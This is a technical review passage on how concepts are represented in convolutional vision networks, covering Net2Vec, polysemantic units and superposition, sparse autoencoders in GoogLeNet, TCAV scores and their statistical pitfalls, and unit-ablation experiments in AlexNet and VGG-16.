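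Batch normalisation considerably reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, even though accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suggest that it "whitens" the activations, evening out their scales and making it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. This would then affect the detectors much as a random rotation does.

They call this an intuition and did not test it. The argument also has a gap, because standard batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit separately and never mixes units. Rescaling by a positive factor is one of the few operations that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU. The unit axes therefore remain special with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation may still change training in a way that makes alignment less likely, but the drop in detectors doesn't show how.

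### Net2Vec: one weight per unit

The rotation test compares single units with random combinations of units. A fairer comparison would use combinations chosen to fit each concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained such combinations for the concepts in Broden. They learned one weight for each unit in a layer and treated the list of weights as the concept's vector. They did this partly because a layer with 256 units has too few for each of more than 1,000 concepts to have its own.

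They learned the weights on two tasks. In the segmentation task, the vector has to outline the concept in photographs that contain it:

M(x; w) = σ( Σ w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k] )

Here A_k is the activation map of unit k, and T_k is the unit's threshold from network dissection. The square bracket equals 1 where the unit exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel belongs to the predicted outline if this value is above ½, meaning the weighted sum is positive. Fong and Vedaldi did this for the 682 concepts with pixel labels and measured the IoU on new photographs.

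In the classification task, the vector only has to tell whether the concept appears anywhere in the photograph:

f(x; w, b) = σ( b + Σ w_k · mean(A_k(x)) )

The mean includes all positions in the activation map, with no threshold. This task covers 1,189 concepts. Accuracy is measured on equal numbers of photographs with and without each concept, so guessing would score 50%.

Only the classifier is a linear probe on the layer's activations. Because averaging is linear, the probe's score is the average of w · a over all positions (plus b), and w is a direction in the usual sense. The segmentation task uses only whether each activation is among its unit's top 0.5%, so its vector combines 256 on-off signals. Success on this task shows that several unit detectors work better than one, which is a weaker result than showing that the concept is linear in the activations.

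The segmentation scores are also more lenient than those of network dissection. Fong and Vedaldi computed the IoU for "dog" only over photographs that contain dogs, so the score doesn't drop if the vector also outlines sheep in photographs without dogs.

For most concepts, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single unit in every layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet:

| Layer | Share of concepts, segmentation | Share of concepts, classification |
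|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

For the remaining 24.3% and 11.9% of concepts at conv5, the learned combination must have lost to a single unit because the fitting went wrong. A combination can match any single unit by setting every other weight to zero, so the best possible combination is never worse on the training photographs. The losses therefore don't show that these concepts are each represented by a single unit. Fong and Vedaldi found that fitting had failed mostly for concepts that had very few examples or covered less than 1% of the image. Of the 133 failures in the classification task at conv5, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 training photographs.

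By the same logic, a small gain from combining units would mean little, so the size of the gain matters. Combining units raised scores two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in self-supervised AlexNets. Fong and Vedaldi take the larger gain as a sign that self-supervised networks spread these concepts over more units.

Combinations also work on a wider range of photographs. The best single unit for "dog" or "train" had an IoU of zero on many photographs of dogs or trains, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. Network dissection adds up areas over the whole dataset, which hides these misses. For "dog" and "airplane", the learned combinations gave sensible outlines even near the lowest non-zero scores, where the outlines from single units were hard to interpret.

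### How many units a concept needs

To find out how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest absolute weights and trained new weights for them. In AlexNet's conv5, segmentation scores peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Adding more units lowered the scores for materials and parts, another sign of trouble fitting the weights. Classification needed more units in most cases. Accuracy was close to its best with about 15 units for scenes and levelled off by 50 for most other categories.

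Most concepts thus need more than one unit but far fewer than all 256. The units with larger positive weights tend to be partial detectors of the concept on their own. For 82% of the segmentation concepts at conv5, units' positive weights correlated significantly with their IoU for the concept. This is consistent with the rotation test. Concept vectors in AlexNet are partly aligned with the unit axes, so a random rotation removes most detectors. But few vectors coincide with an axis, so a combination of units usually detects a concept better than the best single unit.

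Many concepts share units. Some sharing is inevitable, because 682 concepts divided among 256 units is an average of 2.7 per unit, but the division is very uneven. Every layer had several units that were the best choice for many concepts, in some cases more than 20, and most layers had many units that were not the best choice for any. Sharing can also mean that a unit detects something broader than any one of the concepts. Unit 66 in conv5 helps to outline sheep, horses and cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals.

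VGG-16 and GoogLeNet gave similar results in their last convolutional layers, whether trained on ImageNet or on Places365. GoogLeNet scored lower than VGG-16, which Fong and Vedaldi attributed to its coarser grid of 7×7 positions instead of 14×14. Module 4e, an earlier GoogLeNet module with a 14×14 grid, outperformed the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, so the branching design doesn't seem to explain GoogLeNet's lower scores.

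### Adding and subtracting concept vectors

Fong and Vedaldi measured how close two concepts in the same layer are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Among the segmentation vectors of AlexNet's conv5, the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "cat", with a cosine of 0.81, and that of "wheel" is "bicycle", with 0.86.

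The classification vectors have different neighbours, with "dog" closest to "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). This makes sense, since outlining a dog is like outlining a cat, whereas a photograph of a dog usually shows its muzzle too. A concept's vector in a given layer therefore depends on the task used to find it.

Fong and Vedaldi then added and subtracted segmentation vectors, as researchers had done with vectors for words, and looked for the concepts closest to the result:

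| Calculation | Closest concepts, with cosine |
|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky 0.17, patio 0.10, greenhouse 0.10 |
| grass − green | earth 0.22, path 0.21, brown 0.18 |
| tree − wood | plant 0.36, flower 0.29, brush 0.29 |
| person − torso | foot 0.12, hand 0.10, grass 0.09 |

"Sky" is a good answer to the first calculation, but a cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of 80 degrees, nearly perpendicular. Cosines between random vectors with 256 entries average zero with a standard deviation of 1/16, so the closest of 682 such vectors would typically reach about 0.2. The match with "sky" is therefore no closer than the best match expected from random vectors, although this comparison is rough because real concept vectors are not random.

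A random process would rarely pick "sky" as the answer from almost 700 candidates, and "plant" and "flower" are also reasonable answers for a tree without wood. But "sky" might appear only because its vector resembles that of "blue", in which case the "grass" vector contributed nothing. Four calculations without an overall success rate aren't enough to rule this out.

The rankings also seem to leave out the concepts used in each calculation. If c is the cosine between "grass" and "green", then the cosine between "grass − green" and "grass" is √((1−c)/2). Even if "grass" and "green" were as close as "dog" and "cat", this cosine would be about 0.3, higher than the 0.22 for "earth", so the concept closest to "grass − green" is almost certainly "grass".

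These results support the view that similar concepts have similar vectors in AlexNet, as the 0.81 for "dog" and "cat" shows directly. They only weakly support the stronger idea that concept vectors are additive. The vectors are weights for reading a concept from thresholded activations, and Net2Vec doesn't measure how the activations themselves shift when a concept is added to an image, so it can't show whether concepts are composable. Fong and Vedaldi name the method's linearity as its limitation and recommend looking for nonlinear relations between concepts and units.

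### A separate vector for every photograph

Net2Vec assumes that one vector fits all examples of a concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, dropped this assumption and fitted a vector to each photograph. Each vector is fitted only to separate the concept from the background in its own photograph. As in Net2Vec, it has one weight per unit, but the weights apply to raw activations instead of thresholded ones. If a concept had a single direction, the vectors from different photographs should form one cluster.

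The vectors for a single concept often formed several groups. Those for "car" split into near, middle-distance and distant cars, and the vectors for cars, buses and trucks partly overlapped. Mikriukov and colleagues report that training one vector on as few as 50 to 100 photographs averages out the smaller groups.

Part of the spread comes from the backgrounds, since the features that separate a cat from a sofa may not separate it from a lawn. Mikriukov and colleagues regard this as useful because it shows how the network distinguishes an object from its surroundings. But it also means that several clusters for "car" don't prove that the network represents several kinds of car. All six networks in the study have residual connections or are transformers. The method requires neither, so the same test on AlexNet or VGG would show whether concepts form several clusters in plain networks too.

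### Units that respond to several things

Besides Net2Vec's finding that a concept needs several units, researchers have often found that a single unit responds to several concepts. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied a close variant of AlexNet. For each unit, they took the 1,000 photographs or patches that activated it most, grouped them by similarity, and averaged 15 images from each group. Starting from each average, they adjusted the pixels to activate the unit as strongly as possible, which produced a separate picture for each kind of image the unit responds to.

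In the first two layers, the pictures for a unit were all alike. From conv3 upwards they differed more and more, at first in rotation or colour and later in the type of object. One unit in the first fully connected layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. It may be a detector for "something underwater", or it may mix several concepts. Nguyen and colleagues tried two further methods but could not determine which.

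GoogLeNet's module 4e contains clearer cases. Zhou and colleagues found one unit there that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to jets and white ellipsoids. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a third, unit 55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than anything that cats and cars have in common. They call such units polysemantic and propose that the basic elements of a network are directions, not units. They think a network spreads a feature over many units so that it can fit in more features than it has units, and they call this superposition.

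For example, a layer with two units could represent three features by assigning them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which is still enough to identify them. But if all three are present, the vectors cancel and all readings are zero. The scheme therefore depends on few features being present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the general condition as far fewer active features than units, and far fewer units than features.

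Both units in that layer have to be polysemantic, but units can become polysemantic in other ways. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition and traces the interest in polysemantic units back to observations such as those of Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that units also become polysemantic when features are rotated away from the unit axes. In the rotated conv5 of AlexNet, for example, the coordinates mix everything the original units detected, but the layer holds as many features as before. A unit that responds to both cats and cars is therefore not enough to establish superposition.

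### Sparse autoencoders in GoogLeNet

If concepts are directions that don't match the units, it would help to find those directions without a list of concepts to start from. Sparse autoencoders try to do this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

where the d_i are fixed directions, usually many more than there are units, and the f_i are amounts, nearly all of them zero for any given x. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x and for using few directions at a time.

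Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the first five layers of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), training on 5 billion activation vectors from ImageNet photographs. GoogLeNet suited this test because Olah and colleagues had already identified a family of units in module 3b that detect curves, each at a different orientation, with no unit for some orientations. Using artificial images of curves, Gorton found that the autoencoder's directions included the known curve detectors and new ones for several of the missing orientations. Network dissection could not have found the new detectors because none of them corresponds to a single unit.

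The autoencoder also split a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into one direction for each orientation and a third for both. The third direction looked like a failure to separate the two orientations, so Gorton trained more autoencoders with stronger pressure to use few directions. The double-curve direction became weaker and the two single-curve directions became stronger, as one would expect if the unit combined two separate features. However, the pressure itself may also favour splitting.

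When Gorton trained an autoencoder on the whole of GoogLeNet's module 3b, many of the directions it found spread across branches, and even the most concentrated one had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. The module's concatenated output therefore seems to work as one space, where directions combine units from branches that don't exchange information inside the module. Gorton had earlier trained autoencoders on individual branches of GoogLeNet's modules, expecting each feature to stay in the branch with the most suitable filter size.

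In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) continued with modules 4a to 4e, using autoencoders that keep exactly 32 directions active at a time. Many directions in 4b respond to animals facing left or right, and some in 4d respond to parts of dogs. Bozoukov also linked directions across modules by removing the activation vector most related to one direction and checking what changed in the next module. In one chain, directions for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b feed a direction for animal faces in 4c, which feeds directions for white fur and dogs' legs in 4d.

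These results are better evidence for additive structure in a plain network than Net2Vec's arithmetic, because the autoencoder has to rebuild actual activations from a sum of directions. But the sum is built into the method, so an autoencoder would return a list of directions even if the layer were organised differently. Both studies also present selected examples, and neither reports how closely the sums match the original activations.

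## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

A CAV requires only a set of example photographs, which users can collect for any concept. Network dissection and Net2Vec, by contrast, can only detect concepts already labelled in Broden, and sparse autoencoders return directions that someone still has to interpret. Kim and colleagues designed the CAV method for people with little or no training in machine learning who want to know, for instance, whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score.

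### From photographs to a direction

The user picks a layer and collects one set of photographs that show the concept and another set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. Running a photograph through the network produces an array of activations at that layer. In GoogLeNet's first module, 3a, the array is 28×28×256, which Kim and colleagues flatten into a list of 200,704 numbers.

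Training a linear probe to separate the two sets gives weights v and a constant b. The points a where v · a + b = 0 form a flat boundary. If p and q are two such points, then v · (p − q) = 0, so v is perpendicular to the boundary. The CAV is v scaled to length one and pointing towards the concept photographs.

Many boundaries separate the same points, so the CAV depends on the type of classifier. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original code uses a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default. In its standard form, this classifier minimises

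λ‖v‖² + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i (v · a_i + b))

where y_i is 1 for concept photographs and −1 for random ones. The sum penalises photographs that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the first term keeps the weights small. The solution is always a weighted sum of the training photographs' activations, because any other component would lengthen v without changing a single v · a_i.

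A simpler option is to subtract the average activation of the random photographs from that of the concept photographs. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) compared a method of this kind with the SVM in Inception v3, and the CAVs from the two methods had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

### From a direction to a score

Let h(a) be the zebra score, before softmax, that the remaining layers compute from the activations a. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes for a photograph x is its slope along the CAV:

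S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. If S(x) is positive, a tiny step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which this is true:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

For example, take a layer with two activations, the CAV v = (0.6, 0.8) and three photographs of zebras:

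| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |

Two of the three sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. Their average is about −0.03, so the concept slightly lowers the zebra score on average, even though it raises the score for most of the photographs. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could also take the size of the sensitivities into account, but they chose the share of positive sensitivities because it is easy to interpret.

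Gradients differ between photographs because different ReLUs are active and max-pooling selects different positions in the layers above. After GoogLeNet's last module, 5b, the network only averages over positions and takes weighted sums, so every photograph has the same gradient. A single CAV's score there can only be 0 or 1, and intermediate values must come from averaging over several CAVs. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that counting only the sign of each derivative can give TCAV scores a large variance.

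### Is the score better than chance?

Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, instead of relying on a single batch of random photographs. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value one would expect from a direction unrelated to the class:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

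Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. With 500 runs, the test can detect very small effects, so a significant score may still be close to 0.5. For example, an average of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives t = 3.7, which would happen by chance about once in 5,000 tests.

The test can also mislead if every run uses the same concept photographs. Suppose someone uses 30 random photographs as the "concept", and several happen to show savannah. All 500 CAVs will then point partly towards savannah, and the zebra score will probably rise along most of them.

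We can calculate the size of this effect for module 5b if the CAV is the difference of the two averages. A run then scores 1 if the concept set's average activation gives a higher zebra score than the random batch's average, and 0 otherwise. If the concept set's zebra score is one standard deviation above the mean for random sets of its size, it is higher than the random batch's in 84% of runs. The average score across runs is therefore 0.84, which easily passes the t-test. About a third of random sets lie at least one standard deviation above or below the mean.

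Comparing a concept's TCAV score with the scores of many random concepts shows whether it could be due to chance. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) counts a concept as related to a class if its TCAV score differs significantly from the scores of concepts defined by random photographs. If random sets often score 0.84, a score of 0.84 for stripes is not evidence that stripes are related to the class.

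### Relative CAVs

Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often have similar CAVs. To tell them apart, the user can train the classifier on photographs of one concept against photographs of the other, rather than random ones. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) interprets the resulting CAV as pointing from one concept's activations towards the other's. For three or more concepts, Kim and colleagues train a classifier for each concept against the rest, such as stripes against dots and meshes combined. They used such relative CAVs in many of their experiments.

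A relative CAV removes whatever the sets have in common. For example, photographs of stripes and photographs of dots may all be close-ups, while most random photographs are not. If the average activations are "close-up + stripes" and "close-up + dots", subtracting the second from the first leaves "stripes − dots".

When the vector for stripes is trained against dots, the TCAV score depends on both concepts. A high TCAV score means that the zebra score rises from dotted towards striped, which could be because stripes raise it or because dots lower it. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the vector, so their TCAV scores add up to 1 (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero). One concept will look important whenever the other looks unimportant, even if the network uses neither much.

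### Zebras, fire engines and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues tested the standard classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception v3, the two plain networks with parallel branches, but not AlexNet or VGG. They covered every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception v3. None of the concepts was one of the networks' categories.

Many of the results match common sense. The concept "red" was important for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For dumbbells, Kim and colleagues collected just 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine, and "arms" was more important than the other concepts. This fits an earlier observation that images optimised for a network's dumbbell class also contained an arm holding the dumbbell.

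TCAV also revealed unintended associations. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the category "apron", and one of the concepts for race was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The signal for race grew stronger in layers closer to the output, while stripes influenced the zebra score from earlier layers on.

For zebras, "dotted" also had a high score in some layers, such as GoogLeNet's module 4a. The significance test rejected the "dotted" CAVs in those layers, and "striped" ranked first among the CAVs that passed.

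These results show that TCAV can give sensible answers in plain networks, but not how often it does, because Kim and colleagues mostly present classes for which readers can guess the answer in advance. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated one of the experiments, on ladybugs in GoogLeNet. They found that "polka-dotted" was the most important concept in the earlier layers, but "striped" also mattered in the later ones. Ladybugs have no stripes, and Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that the blades of grass in many ladybug photographs caused this result. If so, the CAV for stripes also responds to grass, and "striped" is a misleading label for what raised the score.

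Kim and colleagues found a similar association when they used CAVs to sort photographs. They trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and ranked pictures of stripes by how well they matched it. The top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits. A CAV can therefore reflect any feature that sets the example photographs apart, including features the user didn't have in mind.

### Accuracy from layer to layer

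Even without the derivative, the classifier's accuracy indicates where in the network a concept becomes readable. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy on held-out photographs. Colours were easy to read throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and other abstract concepts rose in the higher layers. The researchers treat these accuracies as rough lower bounds on what each layer has learned.

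The result for colours is weak evidence of what the network has learned. A photograph's average redness is a weighted sum of its pixel values, so a linear classifier could compute it directly from the input image, without any of the network's layers.

Weighted sums alone cannot produce the rise for objects. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove that a layer's weighted sums leave linear separability unchanged as long as they lose no information. ReLU can make two groups separable or undo an existing separation. If objects are easier to read in later layers, it is probably because the network's nonlinear steps have rearranged the activations. The AlexNet results from network dissection also suggest this, with colour and texture units in the early layers and object units in the later ones.

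Training also seems to affect how accurate CAVs are. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet from scratch and computed CAVs for textures after every pass through the data. The CAVs' average accuracy rose with the network's accuracy, and both jumped sharply whenever the learning rate dropped. ResNet has residual connections, so this experiment would be worth repeating on a network without them.

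### Thirty photographs in 200,704 dimensions

In so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any training photographs. With 30 photographs of stripes and 30 random ones in GoogLeNet's module 3a, for example, a perfect classifier exists if some v satisfies

v · a_i = 1 for every striped photograph and v · a_i = −1 for every random one.

These are 60 equations with 200,704 unknowns. They have a solution whenever the 60 activation vectors are linearly independent, which is almost certain for 60 different photographs in so many dimensions. This argument doesn't depend on stripes, so one could shuffle the labels or replace the striped photographs with random ones and still reach 100%.

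A classifier that has only memorised its training set will be right about half the time on new photographs, but it can score much higher by chance if the test set is small. Kim and colleagues made their test set a third as large as the training set, so 60 photographs would split into 45 for training and 15 for testing. Random guessing gets at least 10 of 15 right (67%) in about 15% of attempts, and at least 12 right (80%) in about 2%. Someone who tests dozens of concepts in ten layers should expect a few such scores by luck.

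More photographs help. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 concept and 60 random photographs for each Broden concept in Inception v3, whose layers had 206,169 dimensions on average. The SVM's average accuracy was 93%. Since 120 points in so many dimensions are almost always perfectly separable, an accuracy below 100% suggests that it was measured on photographs not used in training, although training could also have stopped early. The researchers recommend at least 60 photographs per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for dumbbells.

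Random concepts are also a useful baseline here. A classifier trained to distinguish two random sets of photographs should score about 50% on new photographs, and a higher score would indicate a flaw in the procedure, such as photographs appearing in both training and testing.

Neither control shows whether the classifier has learned the intended concept. If all the striped photographs come from a collection of fabric close-ups, held-out photographs from the same collection will be close-ups too. A classifier that detects close-ups instead of stripes would then pass the held-out test and score higher than the random concepts. Photographs from a different source would make a better test set.

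### Captions with a known answer

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV against a known answer by building a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They trained four networks on it with different amounts of noise in the captions. Without noise, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab". At 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead, such as "rabbit".

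A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. Kim and colleagues estimated which it used by testing it on pictures without captions, since a network that relied on captions should do badly on them. They then made one CAV for each class's pictures and another for its caption. For the caption CAVs, they used images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

All four networks recognised cabs well without captions, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in all of them. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose with the noise level. This is good evidence that the score can track what a network uses, although the experiment covers only two classes. Kim and colleagues don't specify the architecture of the four networks, so the experiment tests the method but doesn't provide evidence about plain networks.

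They also asked whether saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a category score, would lead people to the same answer. Fifty raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw maps for one network, trained with either no noise or 100% noise, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to that network. The maps led raters to the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Raters were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

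This is a poor result for saliency maps, but it isn't a direct comparison with TCAV, because no raters had to interpret TCAV scores, which people might also misread.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Visual-TCAV*, with a less favourable result. They added a tag, a letter in a coloured square, at a random place in pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They trained five networks, each with six convolutional layers, on datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures were tagged. The test pictures all had the wrong tag, so a network that relied on tags would make mistakes.

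As the share of tagged pictures in training rose, accuracy on the test pictures fell, fastest for cucumbers. The TCAV scores were right for the network trained without tags. For the other four, they were high for both the objects and the tags, so they didn't show the shift from relying on objects to relying on tags. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV counting only whether a concept raises or lowers the class score, not by how much. If the object and the tag both raise the class score, both can have a TCAV score near 1, even if one raises it ten times as much.

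The experiment was a hard test of TCAV, though, because De Santis and colleagues computed the scores at the last convolutional layer, after which these networks average over positions. If a single linear layer follows, as is usual, every picture has the same gradient, so each CAV can score only 0 or 1. TCAV might have done better at a middle layer.

### An eye-disease network

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one.

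Whether this counts as evidence about plain networks depends on the architecture of the retinopathy network, which Kim and colleagues don't name. They cite Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, whose full model is a set of ten Inception-v4 networks. Krause and colleagues also trained an older model, Inception-v3, for comparison. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) describes Inception-v4 as having no residual connections, unlike the two Inception-ResNet versions it also introduced. Inception-v3 has none either, so the retinopathy network was plain in either case.

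For grade 1 (mild), TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 (moderate). Kim and colleagues link this to the network's tendency to mistake grade 1 for grade 2. Krause and colleagues found the same tendency in their network. Of 125 photographs that specialists had graded as mild, it graded 74 as moderate and 43 as mild.

However, the high score doesn't necessarily mean the network is wrong. TCAV measures a concept's effect on one category score at a time, whereas the network's prediction depends on how the scores compare. The aneurysms could raise the score for "mild" a little and the score for "moderate" a lot. The TCAV score for "mild" would then be high, even though the aneurysms correctly shift the prediction toward "moderate".

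### VGG and AlexNet

De Santis and colleagues also applied CAVs to VGG-16, Inception v3 and a 50-layer residual network, all trained on ImageNet. They used 30 images for concepts from search engines, 120 for textures from an existing collection and 200 for concepts generated with an image model, and compared them with 500 random photographs. Each CAV was the difference between the average activations for the concept images and for the random photographs. They then averaged each CAV over all positions, which leaves one weight per unit, as in Net2Vec.

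De Santis and colleagues report attributions rather than TCAV scores. An attribution estimates how much of a category score comes from a concept, so it includes the size of the effect, which the TCAV score leaves out. To compute it, they scale the layer's activations up from zero to their actual values in 300 steps and add up the gradients at each step. They then give the most weight to the units that best match the CAV and to the places in the image where the concept appears.

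"Striped" had a high average attribution across 200 photographs of zebras, as did "spotted" across 200 photographs of dalmatians. When one of the networks labelled an ox as a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score, which helped to explain the mistake. Attributions were usually highest in the final layer, but "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes contributed more to "golf ball" in earlier layers.

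No published study seems to have applied TCAV to AlexNet. Net2Vec's classification vectors for AlexNet are a partial substitute, since they differ from CAVs mainly in having one weight per unit instead of one for each unit at each position. There is therefore good evidence that concepts can be read from AlexNet's activations, but there are no TCAV scores to show how its category scores respond to those concepts.

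### Why a good CAV need not be the concept's direction

High accuracy on new photographs shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but many directions may be equally accurate. Suppose two units are both 1 for striped photographs and 0 for all others, and the zebra score depends only on the second unit, with a slope of 1. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) all separate the photographs perfectly, but the sensitivities of the zebra score along them are 0, 1 and 0.71. Accuracy therefore cannot be used to choose among them, although the choice determines whether stripes seem to matter to the zebra score.

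A positive sensitivity, in turn, shows only what happens for a very small step. Suppose the zebra score depends on a single activation a as follows:

h(a) = ReLU(a) − 2 · ReLU(a − 1)

The class score rises with a slope of 1 until a = 1 and then falls with a slope of −1. At a = 0.9, the class score is 0.9 and the sensitivity is positive. But increasing a by 0.5, to 1.4, lowers the class score to 0.6. If adding stripes to a real photograph changes the activations by that much, the TCAV score indicates the wrong direction for the effect.

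High accuracy and a high TCAV score together would not establish that stripes have one direction throughout the layer. In the earlier example of horses and shirts, one unit was enough to detect stripes perfectly, even though stripes shifted the activations differently for the horse and the shirt. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) also reports that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent from one layer to the next.

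The network can also treat a concept differently in photographs whose sensitivities have the same sign. The first two zebras in the worked example both have a sensitivity of 0.2, but their gradients are (1, −0.5) and (−1, 1). Raising the first activation increases the class score for the first zebra and decreases it for the second, while raising the second activation does the reverse. Both photographs still count toward the TCAV score as evidence that the concept matters.

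## Does the network use these units and directions? Ablation and editing experiments

A probe can detect a concept perfectly from a layer's activations even if the rest of the network does not use it. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer turns the 25,088 activations from the last convolutional stage into 4,096 weighted sums. There is therefore a subspace of at least 25,088 − 4,096 = 20,992 dimensions in which changes to the activations affect neither these sums nor anything the network computes from them. A probe trained on the same activations can still put weight on directions in that subspace.

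TCAV measures only how the output responds to an infinitely small step along the CAV. In an intervention, researchers change the activations by a finite amount and measure the effect on the output. The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches a unit off.

### Switching off units in AlexNet

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off the units of an AlexNet trained on Places365, one at a time. They set each unit's weights and bias to zero, so that it output zero for every image, and measured accuracy on 200 new photographs from each of the 365 scene categories.

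Unit 115 in conv5 responds to beds. Switching it off reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Switching off a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the "waterfall" category by 50 points, and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring".

Ablating a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points for more than half of the units in conv5, but no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Overall accuracy is the average over all 365 categories, so a 50-point drop in one category lowers it by only 50/365 ≈ 0.14 points.

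Some of these losses must be due to chance, since each is the largest across 365 categories and each category has only 200 photographs. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random directions. They rotated the activations of conv5, set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. Picking the worst-hit category inflates the losses from random directions too, but they were smaller than the losses from switching off units. The unit axes of AlexNet therefore matter to its decisions as well as to the number of concepts that network dissection finds.

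A unit's overlap with labelled concepts also helps to predict which category loses the most accuracy when the unit is ablated. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this category from a conv5 unit's IoU with every concept in Broden. On units from two AlexNets that it had not seen in training, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 categories. IoU, though a crude measure of what a unit detects, evidently captures something that the later layers use.

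Categories depend on more than one unit. The researchers removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most hurt performance on a given category. Removing five units lowered performance on that category by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

### Twenty units per scene in VGG-16

Bau and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020 on the 512 units of conv5_3 in their VGG-16 scene classifier. For each category, they ranked the units by how much switching off each one alone reduced the classifier's performance. They used training photographs for the ranking and other photographs to measure the effect of removing groups of units, so that units ranked high by luck would not exaggerate the results.

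The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ranking did not use these labels, so their match with what ski resorts contain is good evidence that the network recognises ski resorts partly by their contents.

| Units switched off | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy on all 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
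| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives the balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, so guessing would score 50%. If nearly all the network's mistakes are missed ski resorts, it recognises about 63% of ski resorts at a balanced accuracy of 81.4%, and about 7% at 53.5%.

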